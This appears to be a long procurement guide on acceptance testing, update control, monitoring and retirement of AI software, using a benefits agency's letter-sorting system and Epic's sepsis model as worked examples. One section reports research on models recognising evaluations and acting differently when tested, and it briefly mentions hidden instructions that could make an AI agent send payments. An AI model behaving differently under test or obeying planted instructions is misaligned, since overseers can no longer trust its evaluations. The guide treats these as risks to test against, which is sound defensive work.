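One safe form of acceptance test is a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases but staff don't see its output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. From March to August 2024, the second version of Epic's sepsis model scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes. The hospitals could measure the model's errors before they affected any patients.

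A free pilot can leave an agency dependent on a supplier. Gisele Waters, who chaired the work on IEEE 3119, warned in the NASPO podcast that an agency can't easily remove a supplier's product once it is part of daily work. An agency that accepts a free pilot should set an end date, keep the right to choose another bidder and require the supplier to delete its data. Federal agencies can also use USAi, a shared platform where, according to GSA, staff can explore models before making procurement decisions.

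### The acceptance test step by step

1. Sample local data. The agency draws letters at random from several months of recent mail, with no more than one from each claimant, because letters from the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Caseworkers label each letter as the contract sets out. Staff should not pick "typical" letters, since they will tend to leave out the awkward ones.

2. Keep the test set secret. Only the few people running the test can open it.

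3. Apply the agreed disturbances. Staff make a clean and a poor scan of each letter, within the contract's limits, and a caseworker confirms that the poor one is still legible. Some letters keep the faults they arrived with.

4. Fix the pass rule in advance. The agency writes down the number of letters, the errors it will allow, and how it will count timeouts, referrals to staff and letters that turn out to have the wrong label. Both sides sign this before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a supplier that narrowly fails will find reasons to exclude a few letters, and some of those reasons will sound fair.

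5. Test the deployed configuration. The software must run with the agency's own scanners, settings and referral rules, and with the model version that staff will use. If the supplier changes any of these after the test, the agency should run it again.

6. Record failures. For every error, the agency keeps the scan, the output, the correct label, the disturbance and the software version. It then looks for patterns. Ten scattered errors may be acceptable, but if all ten are handwritten eviction notices, the agency should route handwritten letters to staff even though the software has passed.

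The contract should also limit retests. If a product below the threshold has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Each retest needs new letters and should follow a real change to the product.

### How many letters the test needs

Let *p* be the system's true accuracy, meaning the share of all letters of the relevant kind that it would classify correctly. If the test letters are independent, the chance that it gets *n* letters right without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The agency wants a system whose accuracy is below 95 per cent to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so it needs

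*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4*

The agency therefore needs 59 letters with no error. For any threshold *p* and confidence level *C*, the formula is

*n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(p)*

To show 99 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, the system must process 299 letters without an error. At that confidence level, the agency can get a good approximation of the number of letters by dividing 3 by the error rate it will tolerate, which gives 60 letters for a 5 per cent error rate and 300 for 1 per cent.

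If the agency allows one error, the system can pass by making no errors or by making exactly one, which can fall on any of the *n* letters. The condition becomes

*0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05*

and the smallest number that satisfies it is 93.

A test with 59 letters protects the agency from bad products but is hard on good ones. Software that is right 98 per cent of the time would pass it only 30 per cent of the time. The same calculation with more errors allowed gives larger tests that are equally strict on bad products and much fairer to good ones:

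| Letters | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 95% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 44% |
| 208 | 5 | 5% | 76% |
| 336 | 10 | 5% | 92% |

A sensible rule for clean scans would be to test 336 letters and allow at most 10 errors. The agency can scan the same letters again for the poor-scan test, where the 92 per cent limit allows at most 18 errors. A supplier may instead try to show that accuracy drops by no more than 3 points. A statistician should calculate that result from the pairs of scans, because the two scores come from the same letters.

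#### Why small language groups need their own samples

If 2 per cent of the agency's mail is in Vietnamese, a random sample of 336 letters will contain about seven Vietnamese ones. The software could get all seven wrong and still pass, even with three more errors elsewhere. Getting all seven right would also prove little, because software that is right only 65 per cent of the time would do so about one time in twenty.

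The contract requires at least 90 per cent accuracy in every language. Under the formula, showing this takes 29 letters per language with no errors allowed. But a product with 98 per cent accuracy in all four languages would pass all four tests only about 10 per cent of the time. With 103 letters per language and up to five errors allowed in each, it would pass all four 93 per cent of the time. The extra letters should count only towards the language results. If the agency added them to the main sample, Vietnamese would count for more in the overall score than its share of the mail.

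Finding enough urgent letters is harder than calculating how many are needed. Half of each test set must be urgent, but only about 5 letters in 100 are. To find 168 urgent letters for the main sample, caseworkers would have to read about 3,400. If urgent letters are equally rare in Vietnamese, only one letter in a thousand is both urgent and in Vietnamese, so caseworkers would have to read about 52,000 letters to find the 52 that the agency needs. The agency could search old case files for letters from Vietnamese-speaking claimants who were evicted, or ask native speakers to write realistic letters, though invented letters are likely to be tidier than real ones. If neither method provides enough, staff should keep reading the Vietnamese mail themselves until they have enough letters for a proper test.

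### The Epic sepsis model as a warning

Andrew Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without this kind of internal validation. In 2021, their University of Michigan team, which included Karandeep Singh, published an external check of Epic's first sepsis model. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations.

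The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic reported. At the alert setting the team examined, it caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent, but raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert added little for most of the others. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

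Singh attributed the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not think its analysis was wrong. A hospital that had written its own definition into the purchase requirements would have discovered the disagreement before it paid.

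The hospital could have done so with far fewer than 38,455 hospitalisations. Michigan recorded about eight sepsis cases a day, so two weeks of admissions would have supplied 100 cases. If the model had caught 33 of them, the hospital could have concluded that the true sensitivity was roughly between 25 and 43 per cent, which would have been enough to reject a tool meant to catch most cases.

#### What later studies found about the second version

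The second version is better, but its results vary widely depending on how researchers tested it. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in four health systems, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the team had to leave out those who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

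Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The mix of patients mattered more than the definition. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and these patients are easy to classify because they rarely have sepsis. The benefits agency would inflate its test results in the same way if it filled the test with obvious change-of-address letters.

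Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score it gave each patient, but 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour, as clinicians would see them, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after one goes off. With eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

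The figure of 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions from a locally trained version, although they used a different calculation. A sales brochure could still call any of these results "the AUROC". A buyer should settle the definition of a correct answer, the unit it will count and the alert settings before the test, because each can change the result by more than the difference between two competing products.

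### Who can run the test

The agency is usually the best organisation to run the test, because it has the letters, the caseworkers who know the right answers and the installed product. A federal agency may also have a contractual right to test under GSA's clause. Agencies are weaker at statistics and at designing attacks, because few mail rooms employ anyone who can calculate a confidence bound or write a convincing hidden instruction.

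An outside laboratory can supply those skills. The agency should choose and pay the laboratory itself, since one that depends on the supplier for work has a reason to be lenient. The laboratory will also need the agency's letters, under strict confidentiality, because the agency would learn little about how the system handles claimants' faxes from a test on the laboratory's standard documents. If the agency can't afford a laboratory, a statistician could check the test plan in a day or two, which would prevent the worst mistakes.

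Government institutes mostly work on general models and testing methods. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed an agreement with GSA to support evaluation on USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. According to MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*, CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

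This should help agencies that lack their own experts, and it may save each from inventing its own method. But the agreement does not provide for CAISI to run every agency's acceptance tests. A good result for a language model on USAi also would not show how the benefits agency's software handles a crooked scan. The agency should use the institute's methods and run the test on its own letters, with outside help for the attacks.

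### Leaked letters and models that recognise a test

A test set does not stay secret for long if the supplier hosts the software, because every test letter passes through the supplier's servers. The contract should forbid the supplier to keep the letters or train on them, but the agency can't easily check whether the supplier complies. The agency should therefore assume that any letter it has sent is no longer secret, and keep a reserve of letters that no supplier has seen. If a later version gets 98 per cent of the old letters right and 91 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the supplier has probably tuned it to the old ones, deliberately or not.

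A further problem is that language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a second model that checked their answers found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

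A model may still notice tests after it stops mentioning them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two older Anthropic models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up testing unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

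Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test. They tried three families of methods for detecting this judgment from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. A buyer therefore can't ask a laboratory to certify that a model did not notice it was being tested.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, and another in which adding or removing such mentions had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. For the benefits agency, the risk is probably small when the software only sorts letters, because a model has little reason to sort them differently in a test. The risk is more serious with hidden instructions, which a model might resist in an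 obvious security test but follow in the daily mail.

The agency can make its test harder to recognise. The model Donnelly and colleagues trained added its sign to 99.7 per cent of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 14.8 per cent of real users' conversations. This suggests that models recognise a test largely by its format. Test letters should therefore have ordinary names and dates and arrive through the same scanner as the rest of the mail, and the system prompt should not mention an evaluation. The agency could also mix some of them into live mail, provided a caseworker removes them before anyone opens a case for a fictitious claimant. If the software does clearly worse on those letters than in the formal test, the agency should not rely on the formal result.

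## Controlling updates and monitoring the system in use

The benefits agency's acceptance test covered one version of the letter-reading software and a few months of mail. The result stops being good evidence when the software or the mail changes. The supplier may switch to a newer language model that reads print better but handwriting worse. Or a new law may cut the time for appealing a decision from 30 days to 7, making previously routine letters about appeals urgent. The agency needs contract terms that control updates and monitoring to detect unannounced updates and changes in the mail.

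### How much models change after purchase

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers and seven model hosts tell customers about changes to models. Eight of the developers keep a public changelog, but these cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour, and only two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A supplier whose software requested the model by that name would have delivered a series of different products without changing its own code.

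Such changes can be large. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. The model may not have become worse at programming, since stray formatting marks around a program also stop it from running, but either fault would break software that relied on the output. They also cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which sent up to 16 per cent of requests for one model to the wrong place. In their own small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but a single failure is weak evidence because language models' output varies from run to run.

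Customers often find out late about silent changes to an AI system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that detection takes between 24 hours and several weeks. In March 2023, developers took about a week to notice that GPT-4 was behaving differently, and the evidence came from forum complaints because no monitoring alert had gone off. An agency that receives 10,000 letters a month would process about 2,300 in a week.

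Performance can also fall when nobody changes the model. This happened in the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, so controlling updates would not have helped those hospitals.

### Four ways to control updates

With a fixed version, the supplier keeps using the model that passed the test until the agency agrees to a change. The contract has to name an exact version, because a general name may point to a different model next month. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document that customers can keep using one.

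Even specifying an exact model version does not stop the company that hosts it from changing the content filters or running the model at lower numerical precision. Only one of the seven hosts publishes the precision it uses. Customers also have to trust the version label, because none of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one in its published safety evaluation. Such verification is feasible, since the host Replicate identifies each version by a hash that customers can check.

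*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) may have detected a change in a model version that was supposed to be fixed. The same experiment was run on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After checking that the protocol and version name were the same, the researchers concluded that only an unannounced update could explain the result. A fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros, so the result doesn't prove there was an update, but it is a good reason to keep testing a version that is supposed to be fixed.

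Hosts also withdraw fixed versions, sometimes on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days. The agency should ask the supplier which host it uses and when that host will withdraw the model.

Advance notice helps little if the supplier decides which changes are material, as in GSA's clause. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers: a shift in what the model can do or refuses to do, a measurable drift in its answers to a large set of prompts, and a change to any component of the system, such as its standing instructions, filters, document search or tools. The component trigger is the easiest to put in a contract, because the supplier knows when it has replaced a filter. The other two need numerical limits, and Abraham and Bucknall give theirs only as illustrations.

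A trial period, such as the 15 or 30 days in GSA's clause, gives the agency time to test both versions. Zava suggests comparing failed tasks, response times and cost per completed task as well as correct answers. The agency should also check that its testing tools will remain available throughout the trial. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic retired a model, so a team using Evals to test the replacement would have had to rebuild its tests in the same few weeks. The commercial terms of six of the nine developers either ban benchmarking or include clauses about competing products that could cover it, so the contract should expressly permit the agency's tests.

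During the trial, both versions can process the live mail while staff act only on the old version's output. Caseworkers then need to label only the letters for which the two outputs differ. If the outputs differ for 6 per cent of letters, caseworkers would have about 280 to read from two weeks of mail.

The agency and the supplier can agree in advance on which changes the supplier may make, which tests each change must pass and what happens if a change fails. They then don't have to negotiate every routine update. This works only for changes the supplier can foresee.

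The contract should combine all four, with the agency fixing the version by default, requiring notice of every component change, insisting on a trial before the supplier replaces the underlying model, and approving routine retraining in advance. The contract also needs an exception for urgent security repairs, because a two-week trial would leave a known weakness open to attackers. The supplier could install such a repair at once if it tells the agency the same day, keeps the old version available and lets the agency run its tests within a week.

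### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

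The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes. They should be few, specific and testable, and the manufacturer must state whether each will reach every device or only certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and install the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

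In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines the patient. Its plan let the manufacturer speed up detection as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy tissue it classifies correctly) stayed above set levels. A retrained version that was 20 per cent faster and equally accurate could go straight to hospitals. A version used with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new application, because the plan did not mention that change.

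#### What falls outside a plan

A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not list it or if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol when making it. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and most changes to the plan itself need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the FDA's examples. Under such a plan, the manufacturer of a tool that assesses skin lesions could extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but could not add thermal imaging or offer the tool to patients. The manufacturer of a patient monitor could retrain it to reduce false alarms, but not to predict a new condition.

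A manufacturer must not implement an update that fails its tests. FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance allowed a new test only if the failure was found to be unrelated to the plan. Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal.

#### Current guidance and use

The August 2025 guidance is final and replaced the December 2024 version. It is not binding, but it rests on a 2022 law that lets the FDA authorise predetermined change control plans. The equivalent guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency hopes to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots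 next year* (2026). In August, the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it asks how to monitor them after approval. A hospital buying a device built on a language model should therefore expect the rules to change during its contract.

Regulators in other countries are taking a similar approach. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), describes the same three parts and calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The forum warns that some countries may not yet accept such plans.

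Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a plan in 28 (17 per cent) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a plan was used for Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

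#### A plan for the letter software

The benefits agency could attach a short plan of its own to the contract:

| Change | Approved in advance? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer letters of the same kinds | Yes | The new version passes a regression test and still meets every acceptance threshold |
| Support for another make of scanner | Yes | It meets the same thresholds on letters from that scanner |
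| A different underlying language model | No | Trial period alongside the old model |
| Reading letters in Somali | No | New requirement and acceptance test |
| Closing cases without a caseworker | No | New decision on whether to automate the work at all |

The FDA has specialists who review each plan and can take legal action against a manufacturer that ignores it, whereas the purchasing agency would have only its contract and whatever testing skill it can hire. The supplier also cannot describe in advance what another company will do to the underlying model, so the table requires a trial for that change.

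### A regression test on 1,000 letters

Suppose the supplier offers a new version, and the agency runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 letters, for which caseworkers have already agreed the right answers:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 20 |

The old version got 960 letters right and the new one 940, so accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the difference. As in the comparison of bids, only the letters that one version got right and the other got wrong count, and here there are 60. If the versions were equally good, the new one would lose about 30 of them. The standard deviation of that number is √60 ÷ 2, or about 3.9. The new version lost 40, which is 10 too many, or about 2.6 standard deviations. The usual formula gives the same result:

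*z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (40 − 20) ÷ √60 ≈ 2.6*

Here *b* is the number of letters that only the old version got right, and *c* is the number that only the new version got right. If the two versions were equally good, *z* would be this far from zero, in either direction, only about 1 per cent of the time. The agency should therefore conclude that the new version is worse on letters like these.

Using the same letters for both versions makes the test more sensitive. If the agency had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 letters and found the same accuracies, *z* would have been only about 2.1.

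#### From the test result to a decision

The measured fall is 2 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the test does not establish how much worse the new version is. The agency needs this range because a small test can make a harmful update look harmless. With 100 letters, of which the new version loses 4 and gains 2, the fall is again 2 points but *z* is only 0.8, so a supplier could truthfully report "no significant difference".

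A better rule is to accept an update only if the whole range lies below a limit, such as a fall of 2 points. An equally good version that differed from the old one on 60 of 1,000 letters would pass about three-quarters of the time. The agency could reject fewer good updates by testing on more letters.

The agency should also look at how many answers changed. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift between two versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request:

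*D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)*

For the letters, *D* is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6 per cent, if the only outcomes are "urgent" and "not urgent". If the new version had made 30 new errors and corrected 30 old ones, accuracy would have stayed the same and *z* would have been zero, but *D* would still have been 6 per cent. A high *D* is not a failure in itself, because an update may improve answers, but someone should read the letters whose outcomes changed. If 25 of the 40 new errors are handwritten eviction notices, the agency should reject the update even if the overall fall in accuracy is within the limit. For software that writes replies, *D* does not count changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, so the agency would have to mark the replies as well.

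Nobody knows how to reliably pick out the letters that an update is likely to spoil, so the agency can't save work by testing only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that predicts, across different updates, which items a new version will start to get wrong. The agency can still group letters by the harm an error would do and set an error limit for each group. When Chishti and colleagues divided 25 programming prompts by risk, the database and login tasks stayed stable across model versions while the formatting tasks got worse, a difference that an overall score could have hidden.

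Three precautions make the results more trustworthy. The agency should run the old version twice, because a language model may give different answers to the same letter, and those differences should not be attributed to the update. It should add fresh letters to the fixed set at each update, as *RADE* recommends, because the old ones are no longer secret. It should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the one that passed the acceptance test, as the FDA asked manufacturers to do in its December 2024 guidance. Otherwise, five updates that each lower the score by 1 point could take the software from 96 per cent to 91 without any of them exceeding a 2-point limit.

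### Monitoring the system

Ordinary software monitoring covers crashes, error messages and response times. These can all look normal even when the software overlooks eviction notices, so the agency has to monitor the answers too. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running regression tests continuously, not only when a supplier announces a release.

The agency could have the software read the same 200 stored scans every night. The scans don't change, so if the answers vary more than they usually do between runs, someone has changed the system. If the answers stay the same while accuracy on new mail falls, the cause is probably in the mail, the rules or the scanners. The nightly test doesn't check the scanners, so staff should also rescan a few paper letters each month. None of the 200 letters should appear in a later acceptance test.

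#### Input checks

Input checks compare the documents now arriving with those in the acceptance test. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The agency sorts letters into categories and compares each category's expected share, *e*, with its actual share, *a*:

*PSI = sum of (a − e) · ln(a ÷ e)*

Suppose that during the acceptance test 50 per cent of letters came by post, 30 per cent by online upload and 20 per cent by fax, and that a year later post has fallen to 40 per cent and fax has risen to 30 per cent.

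| Channel | e | a | (a − e) · ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Upload | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fax | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, though the PSI depends on how the agency defines its categories. The rule seems about right here. If the software is correct on 98 per cent of posted and uploaded letters and 92 per cent of faxes, the extra faxes lower its overall accuracy only from 96.8 to 96.2 per cent.

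Accuracy can fall while the PSI stays low, mainly because the PSI doesn't measure whether the answers are right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. The shorter appeal deadline is an example of concept drift. If 4 letters in 100 are about appeals and the software keeps marking them as routine, its accuracy falls by up to 4 percentage points, even though the same kinds of letters arrive by the same channels and the PSI is zero. The PSI also misses changes within a category, such as fainter faxes, and unannounced changes to the model, which don't affect the inputs.

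The agency can also calculate a PSI for the software's answers, but the index changes little when a rare answer becomes more or less common. If the share of letters that the software flags as urgent doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the PSI would be only about 0.08. The agency should track the rates of rare but important answers directly.

#### Audited samples and delayed answers

To measure accuracy, caseworkers could establish the right answers by labeling a random sample of letters each month without seeing what the software decided. This works for overall accuracy but not for missed urgent letters, which are too rare. If 500 of 10,000 letters are urgent and the software misses 25 of them, a random sample of 200 unflagged letters will contain about half a missed letter on average. If the software missed twice as many, the sample would contain about one.

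If staff eventually read every letter, they can record whether each was urgent, which gives the agency a complete count for a few seconds' work per letter. If the agency expects 25 misses a month, chance alone would rarely produce more than 35, so it could reasonably investigate at 36. If staff don't read every letter, the agency should sample more heavily from letters where misses are likely, such as those that mention landlords or courts, and weight the results accordingly.

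The agency sometimes learns the correct answer only months later. An appeal in September may reveal that the software misread a letter in March. The agency should count that error against March and treat recent months as incomplete. If it compares March's finished record with August's partial one, the software will seem to be improving. The agency also has to judge a letter's urgency by its contents, not by what happened to the claimant, because a prompt flag may have prevented the eviction that would have shown the letter to be urgent.

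#### Complaints and incident logs

Complaints can reveal failures that no one thought to measure. Claimants seldom know that software sorted their letter, so they will complain about a late reply, not about the software. Staff need a complaint category for late replies, and someone has to check how the software classified each letter. The number of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who have lost their home or don't speak English well may never complain. A single credible complaint about a missed eviction notice should still lead to an investigation.

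An incident log should record the letter, the software's answer, the exact version and settings, the time, what staff did and who was harmed. It should include errors that a caseworker caught in time. The version matters most when the agency later has to show that errors began after an update. In the EU, both sides will need these records for the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires.

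### From investigation to termination

Monitoring achieves little without an agreed response to bad results. The contract should list the responses in order, with a trigger, a deadline and a remedy for each. The figures below are illustrative and assume 10,000 letters a month.

| Response | Trigger | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | More than 35 missed urgent letters in a month, a PSI above 0.1, changed answers to the stored scans, or a credible complaint of serious harm | Supplier hands over logs and version history in 2 working days and a written explanation in 10 | Each side pays its own costs, unless the supplier made an unannounced change |
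| Restrict | A language group or kind of letter falls below its threshold in an audit | Agency sends those letters to staff the same day; supplier has 30 days to fix the fault | Fee falls in proportion to the letters that staff have to read |
| Revert | An installed update fails the regression test, or the supplier installed it without notice | Supplier restores the previous version in 1 working day | Supplier pays for the restoration and the new test |
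| Suspend | Overall accuracy is below the threshold, the fault could cause serious harm and restriction can't contain it, or the supplier can't restore a working version | Agency stops using the system at once; supplier has 30 days to pass a new acceptance test | No fee during the suspension, and an agreed daily sum towards extra staff |
| Terminate | The supplier fails that test, causes a second suspension within 12 months, or conceals a change | Agency gives written notice within 30 days of the trigger | Refund of prepaid fees, help with the handover, and replacement costs up to a cap |

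The agency should require stronger evidence for actions with more serious consequences. An investigation costs little, so the agency can tolerate false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. If each alarm led to a penalty, the supplier would add the cost to its price. Before terminating the contract, the agency should have a test result with a confidence level, an independent check of the labels and a record of the supplier's chances to fix the fault.

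The agency should be free to skip steps when the harm is serious. If a hidden instruction makes an AI agent send payments, the agency should suspend the agent before it investigates. The contract should let the agency suspend the system without first proving who caused the fault, which the two sides can settle afterwards. The supplier should not lose fees or pay for extra staff if the agency's own scanners turn out to be faulty.

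Reverting helps only when an update caused the problem. If the appeal deadline has changed, last year's version will misjudge the same letters, and the agency needs to restrict the system until the supplier has retrained it. The previous version must also still exist. A supplier that builds on another company's model can't restore a version the developer has retired, so the agency should know when the developer will retire the previous version before it accepts an update. The agency should also practise switching back once a year, because a copy that nobody has started for months may no longer work with the current scanners and case files.

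The agency can suspend the software only if it has enough staff to sort the mail by hand. If a caseworker needs a minute per letter, sorting 10,000 letters a month takes about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. The agency should name the people who would do this and have them occasionally sort a day's mail by hand. Termination also requires an orderly withdrawal, including decisions about records, data and whatever replaces the software.

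## Retiring the system

Before it signs the first contract, the benefits agency should settle how it will stop using the letter software, because that is when it has the most leverage. Two years later, the supplier will hold the results for 240,000 letters, perhaps in a format that only its own software can read. The agency will also need the supplier to keep the service running until a replacement is ready, and a supplier that is losing a customer has little reason to help quickly or cheaply.

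The contract should state what the supplier will export, in which documented format and at what price. It should also let the agency extend the service at the current rate, for example by up to six months. These duties must survive termination, but they may be worthless if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the agency should collect its results and logs every month and try once a year to load them into another program. Federal buyers need such terms too, because GSA's clause caps what a contractor pays towards decommissioning.

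### When to retire a system

Repeated failure is a clear trigger for retirement only if the contract defines it, for instance as a second suspension within 12 months. Otherwise the supplier can keep promising that the next version will be better. The supplier, or the company that trained the underlying model, may also withdraw the model, often at short notice.

The agency may stop needing the software even if it still works well. If most claimants switch to an online form with a box to tick for evictions, too few letters may remain to justify the cost. The loss of security support is easier to overlook because the software keeps sorting letters after security fixes stop. The agency should ask when support ends for each component and retire or upgrade the system before the earliest date.

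Someone also has to check for these triggers. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the system an end date and require a named official to approve each extension.

### The procedure in order

The Australian standard and ETSI EN 304 223 cover many of these tasks, but a supplier has to help only if the contract requires it.

1. Prepare the fallback service. The agency alerts the staff it has already named to sort letters by hand and checks how its case system behaves when no flag arrives. If the case system treats a blank field as "not urgent", switching off the software would turn every eviction notice into routine mail.

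2. Run the old and new systems in parallel. As in the trial of an update, staff act on the old output until the replacement has passed its own acceptance test. If the old software is too dangerous to keep using, staff sort the mail themselves in the meantime.

3. Export data and logs. These include the outputs, software versions, settings and incident log, and anything stored with the model's developer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, scheduled the company's store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. Someone should open the exported files and check that nothing is missing.

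4. Test the replacement on the letters that the old software got wrong.

5. Remove access and connections. The agency cancels the supplier's logins and keys, disconnects the scanners and the case system, and sends a test letter to confirm that the old service no longer responds.

6. Delete or archive each kind of record.

7. Tell the people affected. Claimants and caseworkers need to know what has replaced the software, where to ask about an old decision and how long the records will last. Claimants need an earlier notice as well if they will have to send letters differently. If the software misread someone's letter, the agency should contact that person directly.

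The test in step 4 can make the replacement look much better than the old software even when it is no better overall, because the failure record contains only letters that the old software got wrong. Suppose the old software was right on 96 per cent of letters and its failure record contains 200 mistakes. A replacement that is also right on 96 per cent of letters, but makes unrelated errors, would get about 192 of those 200 right. The agency should use the record to check whether known harms will recur, and a random sample to compare accuracy.

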